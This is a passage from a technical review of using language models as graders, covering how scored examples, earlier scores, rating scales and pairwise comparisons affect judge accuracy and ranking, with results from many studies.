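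### Whether the judge already leans towards yes

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the effect is one-sided because the judge already favours Yes. Mostly-Yes examples strengthen this bias, so the judge accepts many borderline answers it would otherwise reject. Mostly-No examples first have to offset the bias, so they do little to lower the acceptance rate. The researchers call this an interpretation, because they didn't record how strongly the judge favoured Yes over No on each answer.

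The table shows little sign of such a lean, since with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers as people did. A one-sided effect doesn't require a lean either. It can arise whenever many rejected answers are close to the cutoff and few accepted ones are. Suppose the judge's score for Yes minus its score for No is −4, −0.8, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 on ten answers, and it accepts the five above zero. If the examples add 1 to every value, it accepts nine, but if they subtract 1, it still accepts five.

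Other studies do find that judges are too willing to accept. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, without giving it examples, whether documents were relevant to a search query. The model accepted at least 90% of the relevant documents but rejected only 30% of the irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked highly. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback on pupils' computer programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. For the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65% of errors were wrong acceptances.

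But on ordinary yes/no questions, *RBCorr* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B leans moderately towards No, as does every other model it tested. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a tendency to answer no. Whether the model leans towards Yes or No therefore seems to depend on what it has to decide.

It also depends on the model. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten newer models check answers to difficult exam questions against the correct ones. The models were right 96.5% of the time on average, but this figure is somewhat inflated because near-unanimous verdicts from the same judges defined the right label for 553 of the 600 items. On the items where agreement was high but not complete, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers, and GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct ones. If Ahmad and colleagues'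 account is correct, mostly-No examples might distort the verdicts of a judge like GPT-5.5 more than mostly-Yes examples would, but none of these studies tested this.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that longer prompts made judges stricter. Wrong acceptances fell from 81.3% of errors with a minimal prompt to 52.4% with a long one. The long prompt included detailed rules as well as 14 worked examples, so the drop can't be attributed to the examples alone.

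### Five draws of a single example

Ahmad and colleagues also ran the whole system on the full test sets, using five different random draws of examples. They call the results accuracy, but the figures are the percentage of answers that the judge accepted, so a more lenient judge would raise them even if the answers were no better. These are the results with four video frames:

| Collection and prompt | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
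|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA, one example | 71.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 | 53.1 | 63.6 |
| NExT-QA, four examples | 57.9 | 57.4 | 82.2 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| MSVD-QA, one example | 73.1 | 77.0 | 78.7 | 65.0 | 78.1 |
| MSVD-QA, four examples | 68.5 | 66.4 | 82.7 | 67.6 | 67.2 |

With one example, scores varied by 18 points on NExT-QA and 14 on MSVD-QA, depending on the draw. On NExT-QA, the system scored 55.1 with no example. The best draw raised this by 16 points, but the average gain over all five draws was 5.9, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval about −3 to 14). On MSVD-QA, one example lowered the score by an average of 3.4 points, from 77.7 with no example. A researcher who tried only the first draw could have reported a large gain on NExT-QA that most other draws would not reproduce.

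In this part of the study, both the judge and the video model that wrote the answers received the examples, so this spread could come from different judging, different answers or both. Ahmad and colleagues think examples with longer answers made the video model write longer ones, which helped when the correct answers were phrases and hurt when they were single words.

Four examples gave much steadier results only if the third draw, in which most examples were labelled Yes, is left out. Without that draw, the range was 4.2 points on NExT-QA and 2.1 on MSVD-QA, compared with about 29 and 16 when it is included. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test prompts with two examples.

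### Choosing examples for relevance judgements

Relevance judging, in which a model decides whether a document meets the need behind a search query, is a cleaner test of the judge's own sensitivity to examples, because the documents already exist and the examples can't change them. In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, Otero and Parapar (2026) also used Llama 3.1 8B. They showed it one document that people had already judged for the same query, and repeated the test ten times with random draws. For many queries, the quality of the judgements changed substantially from draw to draw.

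They then compared examples drawn at random from all the judged documents with examples drawn only from the relevant ones. The table gives the F1 score on three test collections. F1 combines the share of accepted documents that are relevant with the share of relevant documents that the judge accepts. A perfect score is 1.

| Examples in the prompt | DL-19 | DL-20 | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.760 | 0.663 | 0.515 |
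| One, random | 0.835 | 0.778 | 0.697 |
| One, relevant | 0.865 | 0.838 | 0.768 |
| Two, random | 0.854 | 0.807 | 0.710 |
| Two, relevant | 0.869 | 0.841 | 0.741 |
| Three, random | 0.856 | 0.816 | 0.727 |
| Three, relevant | 0.875 | 0.849 | 0.732 |

One relevant document did better than three random ones on every collection. A relevant document for the same query shows the judge what a good result contains, much as a reference answer does. This helped even though a prompt with only relevant examples is as skewed towards acceptance as possible, which may look odd beside the video results. F1 also penalises over-acceptance lightly because it ignores correct rejections. But the benefit wasn't just a quirk of F1, since labels from relevant-only prompts were also better at reproducing human-based conclusions about which search systems differed significantly.

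None of these prompts deliberately paired a relevant document with an irrelevant one, so two random documents might both be relevant or both irrelevant. When Otero and Parapar put every judged document for a query into the prompt, the mixed set beat the relevant documents alone on all three collections, by 0.015, 0.030 and 0.093. Irrelevant examples can therefore help, though the mixed prompts also contained more examples.

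Otero and Parapar also tested two ways of choosing the documents that people judge, from which the examples are drawn. One took the top three results from each search system. The other took a stratified sample of 10% of the documents, keeping the proportions of relevant and irrelevant ones. With three relevant examples in the prompt, F1 on DL-19 was 0.875 for the top results and 0.738 for the stratified sample. The gap was larger with no examples (0.760 against 0.573), and the same was true on the other two collections, so the advantage of the top results can't be attributed to better examples.

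Saha and colleagues tested more directly whether examples should cover a range. They had GPT-4o mini highlight the relevant passages in Wikipedia articles after seeing six examples. They sorted the queries by how much of an article was typically relevant, then drew examples from the low end, from the high end or evenly across the range. They used only hard articles, on which two other models had highlighted mostly irrelevant text. The table gives precision, the share of the model's highlighted text that human assessors had also highlighted.

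| Source of the six examples | INEX 2009 | INEX 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier set, not stratified | 0.252 | 0.224 |
| Low end (little of the article relevant) | 0.342 | 0.285 |
| High end (much of the article relevant) | 0.162 | 0.126 |
| Evenly across the range | 0.226 | 0.227 |

An even spread of examples did no better than the earlier set. Examples from the low end did best, probably because they taught the model to pick out a short passage and ignore the rest, which the other models had failed to do. In the interview study, low examples similarly helped a judge that was too generous. Both results suggest choosing examples to correct the judge's usual mistake. However, highlighting passages is a different task from giving marks, and precision alone doesn't show whether the model missed relevant text.

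### A balanced pair of scored examples

A prompt with one good and one poor example has the same balance as the two sets that kept the video judge's acceptance rate close to the human one. This gives some reason to prefer the pair to an ideal example alone, which would leave the prompt with only a favourable example. The direct evidence about single examples is weaker. Prompts with a Yes example scored 5.1 points higher on NExT-QA and 7.4 higher on MSVD-QA than prompts with a No example, but there were only two draws of each kind, and the two No draws on NExT-QA differed by 5.7 points.

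Other models may be less affected by the labels. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five small models on whether one sentence followed from another, using ten different examples for each label. The label on a single example significantly affected Llama 3.1 8B on two of three collections, but did not significantly affect Mistral 7B on any of them.

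Balance is also harder to define on a scale from 1 to 10. A pair marked 10 and 1 has one favourable and one unfavourable example, but a pair marked 9 and 8, as some in the chatbot study may have been, is closer to two favourable ones. Balance also may not affect graded marks as it did yes/no verdicts, since it had little effect on the essay marks in Yoshida's study.

Balancing the examples also doesn't determine which good text and which poor text to use. Someone with a few dozen human-marked items could try several pairs on them and choose one, or average the marks from several pairs, as discussed below. Comparing only the pairs' average marks could miss differences in how well they agree with the human marks. The two balanced video sets, for example, gave similar average marks but differed in this agreement.

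## Earlier scores and other answers shown to the judge

A number someone has just seen can influence their estimate even when the number is irrelevant to the question. Psychologists call this anchoring. In the classic experiment, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

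A judge reading a two-example prompt sees the examples' scores before it gives its own. Lail and Markham wanted those scores to anchor the judge by showing what a given mark means, but the scores could also pull the judge's own mark towards them, as the wheel did. In the closest tests of this pull, judges saw an earlier score for the same text or other answers to the same question.

### A random earlier score

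In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues at the communications company Infobip had GPT-5.2 write 20 competent but unexceptional texts, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight judges scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

The researchers used three prompts. The first gave only the task, the text and the rubric. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, in lines such as "Prior score: 2.7". A program drew that score at random from 0 to just under 4, so it always implied the text had failed before but was unrelated to the text's quality. Each judge marked each text 100 times with each prompt at each of four temperatures, for a total of 192,000 calls. About 185,000 of them returned a usable mark.

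The table compares the prompt that included an earlier score with the one that gave no history.

| Judge | Change in average mark | Change in share passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
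| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in marks is statistically distinguishable from zero for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. Claude's estimate is the least precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 1.14, because the change in its marks varied a lot between the 20 texts. The effect on the pass rate depends on how many marks lie near 4. Gemma's pass rate fell by 5.7 percentage points even though its average mark barely changed.

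Most of the texts deserved between 3 and 5, while the earlier scores averaged about 2, so any pull towards the earlier score would lower the marks. Marks close to 5 also had more room to fall than to rise, but this can't be the whole explanation. Kapetanovic and colleagues found 60 combinations of judge and text where the average mark without history was between 3 and 4.5. The mark fell in 50 of them, and the average change was −0.23. They tested no earlier scores above the pass mark, so the study doesn't show whether a high one would raise marks.

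Rankings could change because the texts did not all lose the same amount. Averaged over the judges, the code reviews lost about 0.05 of a mark and the other kinds of text about 0.3. The problem would be worse in a collection that mixes revisions with first submissions, because only the revisions would have an earlier score. With GPT-4.1, a revision would score about 0.4 of a mark lower than an equally good first submission.

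The prompt described the random number as a real evaluation. A teacher might reasonably treat a colleague's low mark as evidence about an essay, so the drop isn't necessarily irrational. But the drop defeats the purpose of asking for an independent mark.

### Whether the size of the earlier score matters

Kapetanovic and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-4.1's marks for one piece of creative writing. The average was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. With an earlier score, the probability that the mark would begin with a 5 fell from 93% to nearly zero, and a 4 became the likely first digit. They describe a threshold-like pattern, in which including an earlier score lowers the mark but that score's value (1, 2, 3 or 3.9) makes almost no difference. The effect was weaker in Llama 3.2 3B and almost absent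 in two larger Llama models.

The same study contains a GPT-4.1 result that looks quite different. On a summary about relativity, the mark rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. This is what would happen if the judge averaged its own opinion with the earlier score and gave the earlier score 27% of the weight:

mark with history = 0.73 × mark without history + 0.27 × earlier score

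The mark without history was 4.245 and the four earlier scores averaged 2.475, so the formula predicts an average mark of 3.77. The actual average was 3.82. A straight line fitted to the results gives a mark of about 3.4 after an earlier score of 1 and about 4.2 after a 3.9, and the latter is close to the mark without history. The size of the earlier score accounted for almost the whole drop for this text, so the threshold-like pattern doesn't hold for every text, even among those GPT-4.1 marked.

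Unlike the prompt that only mentioned a revision, the prompt with an earlier score also included an attempt number, and its layout was different. The overall drop therefore can't be attributed to the score alone. Kapetanovic and colleagues say that separating these effects would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number.

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages. The prompt gave an exact number of errors that was either two too low or two too high, and nothing else in it varied. With the higher number, the GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors than with the lower one, close to the difference of 4 between the stated numbers. The counts from two Gemini models changed by only about 0.2. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error when given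 no number. When told there were six, it listed the same error and invented five more.

Size mattered a lot here, probably because the prompt stated the number as a fact about the passage. A model that reports six errors may be following instructions. The mark on a scored example applies to a different text, so a judge has no similar reason to copy it.

A visible score can also help if it is accurate. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, had three models grade 98 health research papers from 1 to 4, with and without the rounded average of specialists' scores in the prompt. Including that average raised the share of exact matches with the specialists in all seven settings they compared, for example from 64% to 84% with Llama 3.1 405B. The models didn't just copy the supplied score. When Preiss and Yang supplied every score from 1 to 4 in turn, the final score matched the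 supplied one in only 32% of cases, and the correlation between the two was 0.32. The effect on a mark's accuracy depends on whether the supplied score is right for the item being graded, and the marks on two fixed examples contain no information about that item.

### Reasoning and warnings as remedies

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on the summary about relativity. In one, they told GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. In the other, they warned it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision history.

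| Instruction | Mark without history | Mark with an earlier score | Difference | Change per extra point in the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | +0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | +0.51 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.01 |

The warning did not reduce the total drop in marks, and step-by-step analysis made it larger. With the warning, the mark no longer depended on how high the earlier score was, but it still fell by almost half a point when the judge saw an earlier score. The warning raised the marks given with an earlier score from 3.8 to 4.0, but this does not show that it reduced the drop, because it raised the marks given without one by slightly more.

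The warning worked better on a different task. GPT-4.1 sorted messages from a compliance system into three categories, and the prompt sometimes included a wrong label, presented as the earlier decision. On 219 messages, the wrong label lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% with the ordinary prompt. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. With step-by-step analysis, the wrong label lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 62.6%, but this drop can't be distinguished from the drop with the ordinary prompt in this data.

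GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so these results leave open whether a model trained to reason before answering would be less affected. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, some with adjustable reasoning, on business decisions with numbered answer options. All seven models' answers moved towards an irrelevant number in the question, by an average of 16% of the scale's length. More reasoning did not reliably reduce this shift. Telling the models to restate every number before answering reduced it in all five test scenarios, but only by about a tenth. With so few scenarios, that reduction fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). None of the scenarios involved grading.

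Deleting an irrelevant earlier score is the surest way to keep it from affecting the judge's score. It is harder to justify removing the marks from scored examples, because without them the examples no longer show what each mark means.

### Other answers to the same question

When several models discuss a question, the judge may read the discussion as well as the final answer. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested whether seeing the discussion changes the mark for an identical answer. Four open models each answered 1,500 questions from three test sets. For each question, they then read six answers attributed to named people and answered again. The six answers were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. Judges marked the truthfulness of the final answer from 1 to 5, once by itself and once with the six answers in view.

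On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Mistral 7B gave higher marks when the six answers were correct and lower marks when they were wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5 7B's marks hardly changed. In Guerra and colleagues' statistical model, six correct answers multiplied the odds of Mistral's mark exceeding any given level by about 1.9 and divided Gemma's odds by about 1.4. On the other two test sets, the marks from Mistral, Gemma and Llama shifted in the same directions as on TruthfulQA, and Qwen's shifted the same way as Mistral's.

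Gemma's scores could have moved in this direction because of a contrast effect, in which an answer looks weaker beside six correct answers and stronger beside six false ones. The full-mark references that Li and colleagues used may have lowered DeepSeek-V3's scores in the same way. An ideal example might instead raise the scores of a judge with Mistral's tendency, so the example's effect would have to be measured for each judge.

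The evenly split set comes closest to showing one good and one poor example. But the statistical model assumes that a split set has no effect and uses it as the midpoint between the other two sets, so the estimates can't show what such a mixture does. The six answers also weren't marked as right or wrong. A judge that doesn't know the answer may take six wrong statements as evidence, whereas it can see from the mark on a poor example that the text is poor.

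Guerra and colleagues also checked whether four of the judges could recognise answers that were known to be right or wrong.

| | Correct answer not shown | Correct answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Known-correct answers marked 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |
| Average mark, known-correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Average mark, known-wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |

The rise to 97.5% overstates the benefit. The known-correct answer was identical to the reference answer, so the judge only had to notice that the two matched. The rubric also changed, from truthfulness to consistency with the reference. The lower marks for wrong answers are better evidence, since the judge had to see that those answers conflicted with the reference. An ideal example brings this benefit only if it answers the same question as the text being marked.

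### Marks that belong to other texts

A line such as "Prior score: 2.7" scores the text being marked without giving any reason. A scored example includes the different text that received the score, so the judge can infer what earned it. A scored example may therefore influence the marks less than an earlier score does, and part of that influence is intended.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, came closer to this situation by testing how earlier verdicts on other items influence a model's next verdict. Twelve models answered yes/no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 similar items with their verdicts. The history changed a model's usual verdict in 15.3% of the comparisons. Five earlier items had about as much influence as fifty. The shift was roughly twice as large for items on which the model's verdicts had varied without any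 history.

Temkit concludes that even an equal mix of earlier yes and no verdicts pushed the models towards "no". But the paper's formula for the shift, applied to its own figures, gives a shift towards "yes", as do its measurements of token probabilities, so the direction is uncertain. Either way, the balanced history shifted the models' verdicts, so a good and a poor example may not cancel out. The evidence is indirect, because the earlier items were turns in a conversation rather than labelled examples, and they had no numerical marks.

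On the physics essays that Yeadon and colleagues used, scored examples brought marks closer to human ones without improving the ranking. Still, a fixed pair of examples has one advantage over earlier scores for ranking, because the judge sees the same numbers with every item. Suppose the examples move the judge's marks part of the way towards 5.5, the average of a 10 and a 1. If every mark moves by the same fraction of its distance from 5.5, the marks bunch together but stay in order. If uncertain marks move further, as Temkit's results suggest they might, the order can change. For example, suppose an unusual essay would get 7.0 without the examples and a conventional one would get 6.6. If the judge is unsure about the unusual essay and moves its mark 40% of the way to 5.5, it gets 6.4. If the judge moves the conventional essay's mark only 10% of the way, that essay gets 6.49 and ranks first.

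A user can test for this effect by changing the poor example's mark from 1 to 3, leaving its text alone, and having the judge mark a few dozen items with each version. If the judge uses the example to learn the scale, the weakest items should rise by about two marks and the best ones hardly at all. If the best items rise as much as the weakest, the number itself is probably influencing the marks.

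## Ranking by a score out of ten

A language model can give every text a reasonable score and still rank the texts badly. Most texts in an ordinary collection are neither excellent nor terrible, so their scores lie close together and small random differences decide which comes first. Whole-number scores also create ties, which have to be broken by something other than quality. A good and a poor example can show the model the ends of the scale, but they don't remove the randomness or the rounding.

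### How often chance reverses two texts

Suppose a judge's scores over many calls average 7.5 for text A and 7.0 for text B, with a standard deviation of 0.7 for each text. Assume the errors are independent and normally distributed. If the judge scores each text once, A's score minus B's has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7 × √2, or 0.99. Text B scores higher when this difference is below zero, which is about half a standard deviation below the mean. This happens 31% of the time.

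Averaging eight marks for each text divides that standard deviation by √8, to 0.35. Zero is then 1.43 standard deviations below the average, and the order is wrong about 8% of the time. It would take 11 calls per text to get below 5%, and 22 to get below 1%.

Most judges give whole numbers, though. The table shows what happens if the judge rounds each mark before reporting it.

| Marks | A ahead | Tie | B ahead |
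|---|---|---|---|
| One call, fractions | 69.3% | 0% | 30.7% |
| One call, whole numbers | 50.0% | 33.4% | 16.6% |
| Eight calls averaged, fractions | 92.3% | 0% | 7.7% |
| Eight calls averaged, whole numbers | 87.6% | 5.5% | 6.9% |

With one whole-number score each, B is ahead less often, but only because a third of the comparisons are ties. If a coin toss settles the ties, B ranks first 33% of the time, slightly more often than without rounding.

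Single marks are much less likely to put two texts in the wrong order when their average scores are further apart. With the same amount of noise, a text that averages 6.0 would score higher than one that averages 9.0 about once in 800 tries. A ranking from single marks can therefore separate strong texts from weak ones but still put many texts with similar averages in the wrong order.

The number of ties in a collection depends on how evenly the judge spreads its marks. In a large collection, the share of pairs that tie is roughly the sum of the squared shares of texts at each mark. If the judge spreads 1,000 texts evenly over ten marks, about 10% of pairs tie. If 500 texts get an 8, 200 get a 7, 200 get a 9 and 100 get a 6, about 34% of pairs tie (0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01), and the 500 texts with an 8 share one place in the ranking.

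### Marks that bunch near the top

Judges tend to give most answers similar scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) took 5,000 prompts from a collection that gives, for each prompt, one answer GPT-4 preferred and one it rejected. Twelve judges scored each answer ten times at temperature 0.7 without a reference answer, on a scale from 1 to 5 and again on a scale from 1 to 10. Preferred answers often averaged above 8 out of 10, and rejected ones only slightly less. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained for judging, gave the rejected answers between 7 and 8 on average.

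Those marks may be fair, since an answer can be good and still lose to a better one, but they are much less useful for choosing between the two. Girrbach and colleagues report how often the preferred answer scored strictly higher and how often it scored at least as high. From these figures we can calculate how often the two answers tied and how often the preferred answer scored lower.

| Judge | Higher (1–5) | Tie (1–5) | Lower (1–5) | Higher (1–10) | Tie (1–10) | Lower (1–10) |
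|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Selene 70B | 50.0% | 43.8% | 6.2% | 56.4% | 34.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.4% | 62.2% | 8.4% | 42.7% | 39.7% | 17.6% |
| Llama 8B | 32.5% | 42.8% | 24.7% | 42.6% | 22.9% | 34.5% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

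A longer scale only helps a judge that can tell the answers apart. On the shorter scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer higher in only 50.1% of pairs, but most of its failures were ties, and it scored the rejected answer higher in just 7.4%. The longer scale cut its ties by about 15 percentage points, and nearly three-quarters of those pairs then favored the preferred answer. It cut InternLM2.5's ties by 35 points, but those pairs split almost evenly between the preferred and rejected answers. If a coin toss settles the remaining ties, Llama 70B's accuracy rises from 71% to 75% on the longer scale, while InternLM2.5's stays at 51%.

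Some models bunch their marks more than others. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), models marked solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, whereas two Qwen3 models, especially the larger one, gave marks close to 10. The researchers also averaged 64 marks per solution from each GPT-OSS model under different prompts. Changing the prompt raised or lowered the marks overall but hardly changed the order of the solutions (Spearman correlations were above 0.9). If scored examples have the same effect, they would change which solutions reach a fixed pass mark more than they would change the ranking.

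### Answers to the same question

When a collection covers many questions, a model's scores can correlate with reference scores overall but still rank the answers to the same question poorly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100 at temperature 0. Across all answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores supplied with the data. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

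Three-quarters of the variation in the judge's marks was between prompts. The judge and the reference agreed fairly well on which prompts had good answers, which raised the overall figure but doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. With ties broken at random, GPT-5 gave the best answer the top mark 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick. Although the scale allowed 101 different marks, GPT-5 used only about 20, and 66.5% of the pairs tied.

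When Landesberg added an obviously bad answer to each set, the same judge's overall correlation rose to 0.82, although it was no better at separating the good answers. Someone who checks a two-example prompt on a few excellent texts and a few terrible ones could overestimate its reliability in the same way.

A better judge reduces the problem. On 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 reached a correlation of 0.70 among answers to the same prompt, compared with 0.23 for Llama 3.3 70B. Choosing by GPT-5.2's scores captured 69% of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a random one, while choosing by Llama's captured 19%.

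### Five points, ten or a hundred

People who write judge prompts often choose a scale out of habit. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models mark the same 150 items on three scales. They compared the average human mark with the average model mark using an intraclass correlation, which, like QWK, falls when one side marks more generously. The last two columns of the table show how reliable each group's average was.

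| Scale | People and models | People alone | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

Models and people agreed best on the 0 to 5 scale and worst on the 0 to 10 scale. But the models agreed with one another slightly better on 0 to 10 than on the other scales, so the lower agreement may come from how people scored. The six men's reliability fell from 0.904 on the shortest scale to 0.836 on 0 to 10, while the six women's barely changed. Agreement with the models fell by 0.088 for the men and 0.026 for the women. With so few markers, the poor result for 0 to 10 could largely reflect how a few people used that scale.

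The result also varied with the task. On chatbot answers from MT-Bench, the 0 to 10 scale did best (0.570, against 0.517 for 0 to 5), although that comparison used only 25 items. Li, Zhao and colleagues also allowed fractions on every scale, so their experiment doesn't show how many ties each scale would create with whole numbers. It gives some reason to use 0 to 5 when the scores themselves must match people's, but little guidance on which scale is best for ranking.

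Converting marks from one scale to another is also risky. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini mark answers on thirteen numerical ranges, changing nothing else in the prompt and giving no examples. They then converted every mark to a scale from 0 to 100. Of the marks on the other ranges, 14.2% differed from those on the 0 to 5 range by more than 10 points. On the 0 to 10 range, 4.8% of marks differed by that much for mathematics problems and 20.0% for answers that had to follow exact instructions.

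Some of those marks would have changed on a rerun anyway, and the worst results came from ranges few people would choose, such as 0.74 to 1.48. But even if 4 out of 5 is a good pass mark, 8 out of 10 may not pass the same texts.

### Reading the mark from the model's probabilities

Instead of averaging many calls, a program can sometimes get a similar figure from one call, by reading the probabilities from which the model would have drawn its mark. Girrbach and colleagues told the judge to reply with only a number, then calculated

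score = sum of *n* × *p*(*n*)

where *n* runs over the marks on the scale and *p*(*n*) is the probability of each. Suppose the judge gives one text a 10% chance of a 7, 60% of an 8 and 30% of a 9, and gives another text 30%, 60% and 10%. The most likely mark is 8 for both. The weighted scores are 8.2 and 7.8, so the tie disappears.

Girrbach and colleagues tested the method in two ways. They first measured how often a judge put pairs of answers in the right order, averaged over ten test sets, and broke ties between ordinary marks at random. Then they had the judge score answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared its ranking with one by GPT-5 mini. The table shows how the results change when a weighted score replaces an ordinary mark out of ten.

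| Judge | Pairs in the right order | Spearman correlation, 22 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% → 80% | 0.30 → 0.45 |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% → 82% | 0.40 → 0.48 |
| Phi-4 | 74% → 80% | 0.38 → 0.42 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% → 64% | 0.40 → −0.15 |

Three of the judges ranked better with weighted scores. On single answers, their scores' correlation with the reference marks was about 0.6 with either method, so the gain probably came from separating answers that would otherwise have tied. Even the best ranking matched GPT-5 mini's only loosely, at 0.48.

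Qwen3 14B did much worse. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities, but it may also have happened partly because Qwen models write 10 as two tokens, a 1 and then a 0. A program that looks only at the first token would count a probable 10 as a 1 and could rank the best answers last. Ranking answers by the probability that the model would say "yes" when asked if an answer was good put 78% of pairs in the right order, so the model could tell good answers from bad. Prometheus, another model trained for judging, gave no usable weighted scores because it didn't follow the prompt.

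The method is harder to use when the judge gives a reason first, as in the school-science prompt. The program then has to find the mark among any other digits in the reply, which *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) did by searching for the word "Score". One of the paper's judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so any mark missing from the list had to be assigned a tiny probability. The probabilities also cover only the marks that might follow the reason the judge has just written, so averaging separate calls captures variation that the weighted score misses.

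### Marks and direct comparisons

Asking the judge which of two texts is better avoids the scale, but its choice often conflicts with its own marks. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had models mark answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. They ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. The marks and the comparisons conflicted on 23.3% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o.

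Besides reversals, these conflicts included pairs where the two answers had the same mark but one won the comparison, and pairs where the marks differed but the comparison was a tie. Wang and colleagues blame much of the problem on the short scale, which gives answers of different quality the same mark. They had the judge use a 100-point scale and weighted the marks by their probabilities, which reduced conflicts to 14.9% for Llama and 22.6% for GPT-4o.

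Greater consistency didn't always bring greater accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's weighted scores with its ordinary marks on the five-point scale, and the weighted score was closer to the human-checked mark only 50.3% of the time.

When a language model compares two answers directly, it can often tell them apart even if it gave them the same mark. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, first by marking each answer out of 100 and then by choosing the better one. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. Where the marks had tied but the reference favoured one answer, GPT-5 chose that answer 78.5% of the time.

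Comparison lost its advantage in a stricter test with four answers per prompt. When Landesberg compared every pair and accounted for the tokens used, comparing answers worked less well than scoring them, both with GPT-4.1 mini and, in a small pilot, with GPT-5. A judge that is good at one method may be less good at the other. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked judges by how well they told good conversations from flawed ones, and the rankings based on comparisons and on scores out of ten were similar but not identical (Spearman correlation 0.81).

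Comparison has faults too. The order of the two answers can affect the verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o mini favoured the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. The answers were deliberately close in quality, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 across the two judges tested. For each question, the average marks of the two answers typically differed by 0.19 points with GPT-4o mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1 mini. The judges still usually picked a winner, and a list of winners doesn't show which wins were narrow.

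Comparisons can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but prefer C to A. Wang and colleagues also counted similar contradictions involving ties, which were more common. They found at least one contradiction in 7.2% of sets of four answers with Llama 3.1 70B and in 11.7% with GPT-4o. Adding the judge's probabilities from both orders of the answers before choosing a winner reduced these figures to 1.9% and 2.8%.

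A statistical model can build a ranking from comparisons that don't all agree. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength *s* and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

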